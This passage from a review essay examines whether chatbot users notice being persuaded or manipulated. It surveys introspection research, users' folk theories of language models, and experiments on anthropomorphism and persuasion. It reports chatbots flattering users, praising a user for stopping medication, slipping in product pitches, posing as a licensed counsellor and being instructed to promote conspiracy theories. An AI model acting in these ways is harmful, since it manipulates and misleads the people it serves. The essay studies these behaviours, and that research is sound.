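In the first experiment, students who read an opposing article moved by 1.79 points on average, but their new belief differed from the old one they recalled by only 0.44 points. They were aware of about a quarter of the change, and the fraction was almost the same in the second experiment. Students who remembered the article better did not recall their old beliefs more accurately.

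Some of this error is probably ordinary forgetting. Students whose article agreed with them also misremembered their first rating, by 0.42 points in each experiment, about a third of the error in the other group. All the students had also just written down their current belief before being asked to recall their first rating, which may have biased their answers towards the current one. Participants in a chatbot study, who moved a slider only half an hour earlier, should remember better. But most people who talk with a chatbot have never rated their opinion, so they have less to remember than the students did.

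Wolfe and Williams draw on the psychologist Michael Ross's theory that people reconstruct an old attitude by starting from their present one and asking whether such attitudes tend to change. Someone who assumes that her views are stable will miss a real change. The theory also allows the opposite error. A user convinced that chatbots change people's minds might misremember her earlier view as further from her present one than it was, and so feel influenced when she was not. The experiments described here show only the first error.

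### "But not me"

After an experiment, the psychologist Elliot Aronson would explain to participants how he thought it had changed their attitudes. He told Nisbett and Wilson that participants typically found his theory very plausible and thought many others had probably reasoned that way, but not they themselves.

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others in *The Bias Blind Spot*. They described several common biases and asked people how prone they and the average American were to each. People generally rated themselves as less prone. The participants, many of them Stanford students, may have been right, and a comparison with the average cannot show that any one person is wrong. Another of their studies provides stronger evidence, because participants who had rated themselves better than average on various traits read that most people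 do this, and most of them still defended their own ratings as accurate.

Pronin attributes the blind spot to the limits of introspection. People judge others by what they do, but judge themselves partly by searching their thoughts for signs of bias. Because biases mostly leave no such signs, people find nothing and take this as evidence that they were objective. Dana might look for a moment when the flattery worked on her, find none, and conclude that it hadn't.

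Research on mass media found a similar gap. *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (Davison, 1983) proposed that people expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves, and supported the idea with a few small experiments. A meta-analysis of 32 studies (Paul, Salwen and Dupagne, 2000) found an average effect of r = 0.50, which is large by the usual standards. The gap alone does not show which estimate is wrong. People may underrate the influence on themselves, which would leave real influence unnoticed, or overrate the influence on others, which would cause unfounded alarm about other people's conversations with chatbots. To tell which is happening, researchers have to measure how much people's opinions actually change.

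For chatbots, the third-person effect has so far been suggested as an explanation more than it has been tested. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, mention it as one possible reason for the result in their title, since a user may accept that a chatbot flatters people without feeling personally at risk. They report no measure that compares how susceptible participants thought they were with how susceptible they thought others were.

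### Recognising a tactic

The mechanisms so far mostly explain why influence goes unnoticed. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, a theoretical paper by Friestad and Wright (1994), explains how people come to notice it. Over a lifetime, people learn what salespeople and advertisers want, which tactics they use and how to respond. When someone sees a remark as a tactic, its meaning changes. A compliment on a coat is pleasant from a stranger at a bus stop, but a customer who hears it from a salesperson may see it as part of the sale, and take it less seriously or start to wonder about the price.

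People can recognise manipulation and still give in to it, as Janice did with her father's guilt trip. Smith and colleagues review research that found this pattern. The research also found that disclosing an adviser's bias can make people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

A conversation that the user started makes recognition harder. A television advertisement arrives uninvited in a slot that everyone knows is for selling. Dana asked a question, and the sales pitch came as the answer. For her to recognise it, several things have to happen:

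1. *She considers that the chatbot may serve someone else's aim.* If she thinks of it as a reference book, she has no reason to look for tactics.
2. *She notices the relevant words.* Her attention is on her mood and her breathing exercise, so she may read past them.
3. *She knows the tactic.* Most adults have met a discount that ends on Sunday. Fewer would have a name for praising a free habit and then making it sound half-hearted.
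4. *She judges that the words are there to move her.* A deadline can also be useful information. If the chatbot is neutral and she makes this judgement anyway, her suspicion is unfounded.

To resist the tactic, Dana also has to adjust her opinion. She does not know how far the tactic moved her, so she may correct too little or too much. If she has forgotten her earlier view, she cannot simply return to it.

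People can complete all four steps without help when the tactics are crude. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people about an early version of their manipulative chatbot, which was often so blatant that the interviewees recognised its intent on their own. The researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

### Predictions for chatbots

| Mechanism | What it predicts for chatbot users | Typical error |
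|---|---|---|
| Guessing at causes | Users blame features that look like pressure, such as deadlines, and overlook tone or the order of options. Strangers who read the transcript guess about as well. | Both unnoticed influence and unfounded suspicion |
| Forgotten opinions | The users whose opinions moved furthest underestimate their change the most. | Unnoticed influence |
| Bias blind spot and third-person effect | Users say that chatbots sway people but make an exception for themselves. | Unnoticed influence on oneself, perhaps with exaggerated fears for others |
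| Persuasion knowledge | Obvious tactics arouse suspicion and lose some of their force. | Unnoticed influence when a tactic looks like help; unfounded suspicion when help looks like a tactic |

These predictions partly conflict. If persuasion knowledge protects people, users who feel manipulated should change their beliefs less than users who don't. But feeling manipulated should have little to do with the amount of belief change if people are only guessing at causes. A very pushy chatbot could also increase both suspicion and belief change. Later sections cover experiments that measured both, but a correlation would not show which prediction is right, because distrustful people may suspect more and change their beliefs less whatever the chatbot does. A better test would randomly assign people to an obvious or a disguised version of the same tactic.

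The mechanisms also lead to different predictions about a user who has read that chatbots manipulate people. She should report that a chatbot manipulated her if she explains her own opinions with general theories, but that it manipulates others if she has a bias blind spot. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence contains both patterns. Readers of the job application described the influences on them much as outsiders predicted, while Aronson's participants accepted an explanation for everyone except themselves. Perhaps people readily admit to influences that seem reasonable, such as good grades raising their opinion of someone's intelligence, and deny those that would make them look weak. If so, users would be least likely to report the influences they would resent most.

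Ericsson and Simon's work suggests asking users about a chatbot's influence during the conversation, while the relevant sentence is still in mind. But they also found that reporting thoughts changes them when the instructions ask people for information they would otherwise have ignored. Asking Dana halfway through whether the chatbot is trying to sell her something would prompt the first step of recognition, which she might never have reached on her own.

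## Users' own theories of how chatbots work

Whether Dana looks for a sales pitch depends on what she thinks a chatbot is. Most users have some explanation of how chatbots work, pieced together from their own chats, the news and comparisons with older technology. Researchers call this a *folk theory*. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes folk theories as intuitive, informal explanations, often partial and unspoken, that guide how people act towards a technology. Engineers can hold folk theories too, because "folk" refers to the kind of explanation rather than the person. Many researchers use *mental model* to mean much the same thing.

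This line of research began with social media feeds. Facebook uses an algorithm to choose which of their friends' posts people see. In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues reported that more than half of the 40 Facebook users they studied did not know this. Some had wrongly assumed that friends whose posts were missing had chosen to exclude them. Two years later, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz published *Algorithms ruin everything*, a study of tweets protesting against a rumour that Twitter would introduce an algorithmic feed. The protesters had not yet seen the feed and were objecting to what they believed an algorithm would do. In both cases, people's theories affected whom they blamed.

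### Where the answers come from

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it responds to a question. According to an analysis of the data, *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database and 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses. Another 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the accurate option, that it guesses which words should come next. Regular users did no better, at 27%, so experience alone does not seem to correct these mistakes.

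Multiple-choice questions show which answer people prefer, but not how they think a chatbot works. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews from 2023 in which 19 ChatGPT users explained and sketched how they thought it worked. Four could barely explain it, and one of them called it "some kinds of magic". Eight pictured a "super searcher" that picks out keywords, searches the internet or a database and combines what it finds. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a "stochastic parrot", a critics' phrase for a program that strings words together by probability.

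The search theory has since become more accurate, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people at a London university use Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up the health effects of an ingredient and plan a day out. Most thought it ran a web search and summarised the results, which is close to what Copilot does. But a language model writes the summary, and it can misstate a source or cite an irrelevant one.

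In focus groups reported in *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026), participants formed their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. Copilot may have encouraged the comparison with a search engine by displaying messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it worked.

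### What the company wants

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 Americans go through the steps of booking a hotel with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, then draw where their information went. Everyone drew ChatGPT passing their details straight to the travel service and left out OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. For Gemini, 12 of the 21 included Google. Four of them saw Gemini and Google as the same thing, and their feelings about the company carried over to the chatbot. One refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while another was unworried because Google was familiar. Overall, participants trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini.

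People who leave OpenAI out of a drawing may still believe that it has interests, but those who do not think of the company at all are unlikely to ask what it gains from a reply. They may distrust the industry anyway. In a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 59% did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly.

Copilot's users considered commercial motives because they knew about sponsored results from Google and social media. Several suspected that websites might pay to appear in its answers. They were mostly unconcerned when Copilot linked to Microsoft's own pages, and one called it "basic business". These users saw a commercial aim but didn't find it unfair, so they did not perceive it as manipulation.

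### What the chatbot remembers, and whether it is neutral

Users often treat a chatbot's memory as one thing, but Lin distinguishes three kinds. The model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, stay fixed in ordinary use. The current conversation is available only while it fits in the *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. The product may also store profiles or old chats separately and insert parts of them into later conversations.

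Eight of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought ChatGPT's developer used their messages only to judge the quality of its replies, while ten thought the messages could become training data. One of the ten believed she was training a personal version, because its replies improved as a conversation went on. A longer conversation gives the model more to work with, which is enough to explain the improvement. Mistakes like this could make people too suspicious or not suspicious enough. A user who thinks the chatbot keeps nothing from earlier conversations may dismiss a well-aimed sales pitch as coincidence, while one who thinks it keeps everything may mistake a lucky guess for surveillance.

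Some participants in *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, called AI objective and unbiased. The researchers wondered whether they meant that it was impartial or only that it lacked an individual's point of view. The difference matters because a chatbot with no opinions of its own can still follow instructions to sell something.

Other users believe that a chatbot is neutral underneath and that the company restricts what it says. Lin considers this a misconception, because the training that makes a model polite or cautious changes the same weights that hold its knowledge. Removing that training would not uncover a neutral model either, since the text it first learned from has biases and gaps. But some chatbots do have separate filters, so users are sometimes right to suspect censorship. The official app of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for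 example, interrupts or overwrites replies on politically sensitive topics, and the model's training produces further refusals.

### *The Siren Song of LLMs*

In these studies, people explained how chatbots work in general. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, tested whether people recognise manipulation in particular replies. The paper covers "dark patterns", a term from web design for layouts that trick or pressure users, such as a hidden opt-out button. In a chatbot, a dark pattern is a manipulative or deceptive way of talking, whether or not anyone planned it.

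The researchers listed eleven dark patterns from earlier literature and 482 reported chatbot incidents. For each pattern, they wrote a short scenario with two replies to the same message, one containing the pattern and a neutral one of similar length and tone. They interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a chatbot at least five times in the past month. Participants saw the replies in random order and did not know that one of each pair contained a dark pattern. The interviewer first asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, then defined the pattern for participants who saw nothing wrong. All participants said which reply they preferred, and those who perceived manipulation said who was responsible.

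| Pattern | What the chatbot did | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Played a Disney princess and became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old | 31 of 34 recognised it |
| Brand favouritism | Listed products for sale when asked which light colour helps sleep | 31 recognised it |
| Simulated authority | Posed as a licensed mental health counsellor | 29 recognised it |
| Interaction padding | Explained a simple coding bug at great length | 19 recognised it; some others saw thoroughness |
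| Excessive flattery | Guessed that the user had a very high IQ | 17 recognised it; some others saw politeness |
| Opaque training data | Summarised an article from behind a paywall | 15 recognised it |
| Sycophantic agreement | Congratulated the user on stopping medication | Some distrusted the agreement; one found it "heart-warming" |
| Ideological steering | Gave a politically slanted answer about an election | Many doubted its neutrality |
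| Intimacy probing | Suddenly asked personal questions | Many were unsettled; one thought it would be fun |
| Profiling | Drew personal conclusions from earlier messages | Several felt that it had crossed a line |
| Opaque reasoning | Supplied academic references that were probably invented | Some recognised this from their own experience |

Participants mostly reacted to broken rules, such as a false licence or an unrequested advertisement, and overlooked behaviour they expected from any chatbot. Some were satisfied once the question was answered and ignored the rest. Others doubted themselves. One who knew little about AI said of the flattering reply that she would "immediately assume that the AI is right".

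The participant who found the praise for stopping medication heart-warming changed her mind and felt deceived after reading the neutral reply, which urged the user to see a doctor. Outside an experiment, people don't have a second reply for comparison, so they may recognise manipulation less often.

The totals are uncertain. Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%). The count for flattery is 17 people in one place and 25 in another. The higher figures may include people who agreed only after hearing the definition, but the paper does not explain the difference.

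A larger gap in the evidence is that the paper does not report how often participants called a neutral reply manipulative. A participant who called every reply manipulative would have recognised all eleven patterns, so the scores do not show how well people distinguish manipulative replies from neutral ones. Some of the "misses" are also debatable. For example, summarising a paywalled article may wrong the publisher, but it is hard to see how it manipulates the reader. Each pattern also appeared in only one scenario, so participants may have missed the flattery because of how that reply was worded.

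In 57 of the 310 cases, participants preferred the reply they had recognised as manipulative. Only one of 31 did so for brand favouritism, compared with 8 of 25 for flattery. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

Participants also disagreed about who was to blame. For the fake counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For the doubtful references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. For the flattery, six blamed the user, and one person argued that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. Some thought that disclaimers made the company's responsibility unclear. People appear to have assigned blame according to what they guessed the cause was, since a false licence looks like someone's decision and an invented reference looks like a malfunction. But the researchers had written the replies, basing them on real incidents,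 so there was no single true culprit to check the answers against.

### How a theory directs suspicion

Suppose Dana thinks that the chatbot retrieves facts. She expects them to be correct, so she watches for errors. She confirms that the paid app it recommends exists, that the discount ends on Sunday and that a study it mentions is real, and she concludes that the advice is sound. But the chatbot left out a free app, and she won't discover that by checking its sentences one at a time.

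Copilot's users similarly took citations as a sign of accuracy, mostly without opening them. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, trusted a link because it seemed to come from a health service. It led to a training site about talking with people in distress that had the word "thyme" in its name. The participant became less certain but still judged the answer correct because it sounded logical. When people wanted to verify an answer, they often used a search engine, which they believed was Copilot's own source. Seymour and colleagues point out that this check may lead back to the same sources.

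Suppose Dana thinks the company censors an otherwise honest chatbot. She asks whether she can stop taking an antidepressant, and it tells her to speak to her doctor. She expected a frank answer, so she notices the refusal. She blames the company and may even infer that the hidden answer is yes. She may then rephrase the question until the chatbot says yes, and trust that reply more than the safer first one because it seems uncensored. But the refusal may have been ordinary caution, and the later reply may be sycophancy.

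People with different theories can also interpret the same odd reply differently. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical answers. People with a computing background or long experience of chatbots treated these answers as errors and carried on, while novices saw the chatbot as acting on its own and found it uncanny. Treating odd replies as errors could, however, lead experienced users to dismiss real steering as a glitch.

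These studies do not show that the theories caused the suspicions. Experience can produce both, as with a participant in the dark-patterns study who distrusted the product list because a chatbot had once given them "random Amazon links". To separate the effect of theories from that of experience, researchers could randomly assign people to learn different theories and then show all of them the same replies.

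A user's theory can be useful without being accurate. "Someone is probably paying for this recommendation" is a crude account of Dana's chatbot that ignores how language models work, but it would lead her to ask the right question. The search theory is also useful for Copilot if users open the links, but it is false for a chatbot that answers from its training alone, where there may be no source to find. The belief that a machine has no reason to mislead anyone is worse because it gives users a reason to stop checking whether they are being misled. One participant in the dark-patterns study took a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" with "no room for deception or manipulation".

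An accurate theory can also mislead users. "It only predicts the next word" is true of the model, but Dana could wrongly conclude from it that nobody is trying to sell her anything. The company's instruction works by changing which words the model is likely to produce. Shi and colleagues suggest that users who deny that chatbots have any intentions may resist some influence but overlook subtle cues. They did not measure this, but they found no clear relation between participants' self-rated knowledge of AI and how many patterns they recognised.

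### What users accuse chatbots of

Many accusations appear in app reviews. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, in *My AI is Lying to Me*, searched three million reviews of 90 AI apps for reports of *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false or nonsensical statements by a model. Despite the title, a hallucination need not involve any attempt to deceive. *Understanding the Challenges and Promises of Developing Generative AI Apps* (2025) used a language model to sort 676,066 reviews of 173 apps by topic, and content policy and censorship was among the ten most discussed. The sorting was 91% accurate, which measures how well the labels fitted the reviews, not how many of the complaints were justified.

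Neither study reports how often researchers confirmed the cause of a complaint, and they could hardly have done so from reviews alone. A review rarely includes the whole conversation, and almost never the company's instructions or training records. Researchers can count how many people say a chatbot lied, but they can't tell from reviews how many of those chatbots had a hidden incentive.

Researchers can only partly check users' theories against a transcript. One Copilot user thought the chatbot was not allowed to give an opinion on a current event, so it "sneaks in an article" that might reflect one. Seymour and colleagues had saved the chats and could check which articles Copilot cited, but not why it had chosen them, and they noted that any news article is likely to have some political leaning. When Shi and colleagues collected incidents, they chose not to require evidence of intent, because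 outsiders often cannot tell whether a company designed a behaviour or it emerged from training. Developers have better evidence, but even OpenAI offered only an early assessment of what had made ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025.

Users can correctly notice that a chatbot made a false statement but misunderstand why. Suppose Dana's chatbot recommends an app and, after a very long conversation, denies having mentioned it. She might say it is gaslighting her, or deliberately trying to make her doubt her own memory. If the recommendation has dropped out of the context window, the model has no record of it and its denial is an error. Dana would then be wrong to suspect manipulation, but the false denial would still be a fault worth reporting.

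## How seeing a chatbot as human-like affects suspicion and persuasion

Someone who accuses a chatbot of gaslighting is crediting it with an intention. This is a form of *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human qualities such as feelings, intentions or understanding to a machine. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the characters language models play may really have beliefs and intentions, in which case attributing these to them would not be the error that the term suggests. Whether or not the characters have them, users' impressions of a chatbot could affect both what users suspect and what they come to believe.

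### Kinds of human-likeness

Dana might think her chatbot is *intelligent*, in that it knows things and reasons well. She might think it has *feelings*, such as pleasure at her progress, or *intentions*, such as a goal it is pursuing by recommending the paid app. Or she might find its manner *warm*, as people find a recorded voice warm, without believing anything about its mind. Any of these perceptions, or seeing no human qualities in it at all, could make her easier to persuade or more suspicious.

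| Dana's impression | Why it might make her easier to persuade | Why it might make her more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| It is intelligent | It probably knows which apps work | Something clever could outwit her |
| It has feelings | It cares how she is doing | Feelings can bias advice |
| It has intentions | It means to help | It may mean to sell her something |
| It is warm | She relaxes, as she would with a friend | Salespeople are warm too |
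| It is only a tool | A tool wants nothing, so it has no reason to mislead her | A tool can be faulty, and somebody else set it up |

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, suggest that people who form a trusting, emotionally dependent relationship with a chatbot may struggle to tell when to be sceptical of its replies. They add that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people's beliefs easier to change.

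People do distinguish between these qualities. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults how far ChatGPT was capable of 20 mental states. The answers fell into two groups, which the researchers call intelligence (memory, planning, reasoning) and experience (happiness, fear, guilt). On a scale from 1 to 100, ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

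Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about 40 capacities in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, and found that "having intentions" grouped with emotions rather than with reasoning. Ratings for intentions and four related items, including free will and self-awareness, averaged about 2.2 out of 7 in August 2025. When asked directly, most people seem to doubt that a language model intends anything, though they can still suspect the company behind it.

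People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, and 75% then rated it as conscious on a five-point scale. But when asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Far more mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). A high rating for consciousness may mean little more than that the chat went smoothly. Among the Americans in Colombatto and colleagues' study, 43% chose the lowest possible rating.

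### Companion, tool or machine

Chen and colleagues tried to change such impressions by randomly assigning 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three five-minute videos or no video. One video explained how language models produce text, another described the models as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as possible companions with agency and intentions.

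The companion video raised ratings of language models' cognitive capacities (5.00 out of 7, against 4.47 for everyone else) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were inferring others on their own. Yet people who had watched the companion video reported the least trust in what language models produce, at 4.31 out of 7, while those who had watched the tool video reported the most, at 4.77. This fits the last row of the table better than the idea that people trust a chatbot because they see it as a friend.

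A second experiment, with 604 people, measured reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, after reading a reply from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. The five-minute video they had seen hardly affected this rate, although it had changed what they thought a language model was. The change in opinion was also fragile, since viewers of the companion video rated the models' cognitive capacities lower if they had already worked through Theta's replies.

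The machine video reduced reliance only when a reply contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched the video agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. Thinking of a chatbot as a machine may prompt people to look for malfunctions. That would help somewhat against a muddled answer, but less against a coherent sales pitch like the one from Dana's chatbot.

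Chen and colleagues measured trust and agreement but did not ask participants whether they felt manipulated. They also did not measure changes in belief, because participants gave no answer of their own before reading Theta's.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Colombatto and colleagues recorded participants' answers before and after showing them advice. Participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they were told was ChatGPT's choice, and could then switch. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, so it was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. Participants switched in 58% of the cases where the advice contradicted them, and their accuracy did not improve.

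People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Those who thought it had more feelings switched slightly less, and ratings of its consciousness correlated with switching at −0.10. The researchers describe this as strong evidence against the idea that people who see a chatbot as conscious are more willing to take its advice.

Dohnány and colleagues treat the switches as belief shifts. That is reasonable for a question with a factual answer, though someone who was only guessing at first could switch without being convinced of anything. A greater problem is that the link is only a correlation, and enthusiasm for the technology might lead someone both to call ChatGPT intelligent and to follow its advice. Feelings are also irrelevant to population figures. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion may matter more when the advice concerns relationships or mental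 health, as Dana's questions did.

The study also found that people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more. A questionnaire about trust alone would have suggested that they did. Trust in ChatGPT's advice on this particular task, however, had a correlation of 0.58 with switching.

### A human-like manner

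Developers can control a chatbot's manner more than they can control people's beliefs about minds. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of one chatbot. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its reply times, showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. The plainest had a robot emoji and stuck to the task.

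People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on the five-point scale, but no higher for intelligence, competence or consciousness. It did not raise trust everywhere, whether the researchers measured trust with survey questions or with a game in which players decide how much money to entrust to a partner. Design choices that increased trust in some countries could reduce it in others. The mixed effect on trust is roughly what one would expect if people follow advice because they think the adviser is intelligent, since the human-like design did not make the chatbot seem more intelligent. The conversations were about harmless topics, and nobody was trying to change the participants' minds.

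In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 adults that they were trying out a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026). A more conversational version of the assistant greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing, according to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век.

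People trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the style weakening what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot exercise judgement or sense emotion. The style did not strengthen the opposite stereotype, that machines are accurate and objective.

Participants also rated the information itself as more credible when the assistant was chatty. Credibility ratings are closer to a measure of belief than trust ratings are, but without ratings from before the chat, they can't show that beliefs changed. The experiment also doesn't show whether anyone felt manipulated, since a participant who distrusted the assistant may have thought it was badly made. Some participants could check the claims by clicking a button, and those who did found them less credible. When checking was optional, 61 of 122 people did it.

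### Believing that the partner is human

Someone who thinks a chatbot's messages are typed by a person is mistaken about who is writing, which goes beyond anthropomorphism. Experiments that create this mistake are useful because they change the apparent source while keeping the arguments much the same.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject, and to rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued against the belief over two rounds of conversation. The researchers told some participants they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert", and varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or human-like tone.

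Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the tone made a detectable difference. Of the people given the "expert" label, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI. The researchers concluded that the facts and evidence were what persuaded people.

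This experiment measured changes in belief, but not trust or perceived manipulation. It had no group that skipped the debunking conversation, so the 10-point fall in belief cannot be attributed to the conversation alone. The comparison between labels is more reliable because it was randomised, although more people dropped out of the "expert" group. Boissin told PsyPost that the finding does not mean the source never matters, and that the team planned to test chatbots presented as adversarial or untrustworthy (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*).

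A later experiment with a similar design had a different result. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people in Britain and the United States with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew that their partner was an AI, while others believed it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group chatted with the model about the fire department. The final sample was 554 people.

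| Group | Average change in confidence | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Told the partner was an AI | −7.1 points | −7.9 points |
| Told the partner was human | −12.9 points | −13.8 points |
| Control | +0.8 points | |

In this study, the AI was nearly twice as persuasive when it was labeled human. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and that the public may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier study. Excluding 87 people who suspected that their "human" partner was an AI may also have contributed, since it could have left the more easily persuaded in that group. Boissin and colleagues tried a similar exclusion and still found no difference between the labels, so this is unlikely to be the only reason the results differ.

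Ballot and colleagues also came closer than the other researchers to measuring suspicion. They asked participants whether their partner had "tried to force their opinion on me" and whether its reasoning was biased. People who knew they were talking with an AI felt more pressure (d = 0.26) and thought their partner less neutral (d = 0.52) than people who didn't know, although both groups talked with the same model under the same instructions. The group that felt less pressure had been deceived by a partner with a false backstory, artificial delays and occasional spelling mistakes. Part of this contrast follows from the design, because the researchers excluded anyone who noticed the deception, but it shows that feeling less pushed is poor evidence of having been treated honestly.

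A statistical analysis linked about 4 points of the human label's advantage to perceived neutrality. But participants judged neutrality only after the debate, and people who have just changed their minds may decide that the other side was fair.

The study also tested, as few others have, whether seeing a chatbot as acting deliberately is related to being persuaded by it. The roughly 185 participants in the AI group rated how far they agreed with statements such as "The AI could have chosen not to respond in this way." Their ratings had a correlation of 0.02 with how much their beliefs changed, so those who saw the chatbot as acting deliberately were about as easy to persuade as those who did not.

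### When trust and influence diverge

Studies of human-like chatbots often report trust rather than influence because trust is easy to measure, but the two sometimes move in opposite directions. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk with one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. The chatbots differed in whether they sounded optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent and came away in a lower mood, yet they tended to donate more. This was only a tendency, and the chatbots' overall personalities had no clear effect on donations. Across all participants, those who trusted their chatbot more were more likely to give. Trust can therefore help predict who will donate without showing which chatbot will raise more money.

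High trust in a chatbot does not show that its influence is honest, either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They instructed language models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Both approaches changed beliefs substantially. People whose chatbot had promoted the theory reported more trust in AI than those whose chatbot had debunked it, and rated their chatbot as more informative and collaborative.

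People can doubt a chatbot's motives without seeing it as human-like, and those doubts can reduce its influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that telling people a model was politically biased made it less persuasive. In the group that received the heavier treatment, ratings of the model's persuasiveness fell by 0.31 SD, while general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10 SD. People can believe a model is slanted, as they might believe a newspaper is, without supposing that it wants anything.

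### How much human-likeness explains

The evidence suggests that anthropomorphism has a modest effect on how much chatbots influence people. A friendly manner can make false health advice more credible, and labelling an argument about COVID-19 as coming from a human can make it more effective, but people also change their minds when they know they are arguing with a machine. Following advice is most clearly linked to how intelligent people think the chatbot is, and a user can in principle see a chatbot as very intelligent without seeing it as a companion at all. Nearly all of these studies concern factual questions or debunking, where arguments matter most. They provide little evidence about months of conversation with a chatbot that someone regards as a friend, the case that most worries Dohnány and colleagues.

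Suspicion is harder to explain because researchers have rarely measured it. Perceived manipulation includes feeling pushed and doubting a partner's neutrality, but a user can feel pushed by someone who is open about their aims. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, the label "AI" raised these feelings and "human" lowered them, so making a chatbot seem more human may make people less suspicious of it. But telling people that a journalist is typing is a much stronger intervention than giving a chatbot a name and an emoji. None of the experiments changed only whether people thought a chatbot had intentions and then asked those people whether it was trying to manipulate them.

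Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch a companion video or a tool video, then to talk to a selling chatbot like Dana's or a neutral one, and measure both belief shifts and perceived manipulation. If the companion video lowered suspicion of both chatbots equally, it would have made people more lenient but not necessarily worse at telling the two apart. If it lowered suspicion only of the selling chatbot, it would have made a real attempt at manipulation harder to notice. Researchers could then use the belief ratings to check whether the people who suspected less also moved further towards paid apps.

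## Influence that users do not notice

In several experiments, a chatbot or writing assistant changed people's beliefs or choices while most of them gave no sign of noticing. The evidence for these changes is generally good because researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the software. The evidence that people did not notice varies more in quality. Some researchers asked participants directly whether the software was biased, while others inferred unawareness from how much participants liked it.

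### How researchers judge whether people noticed

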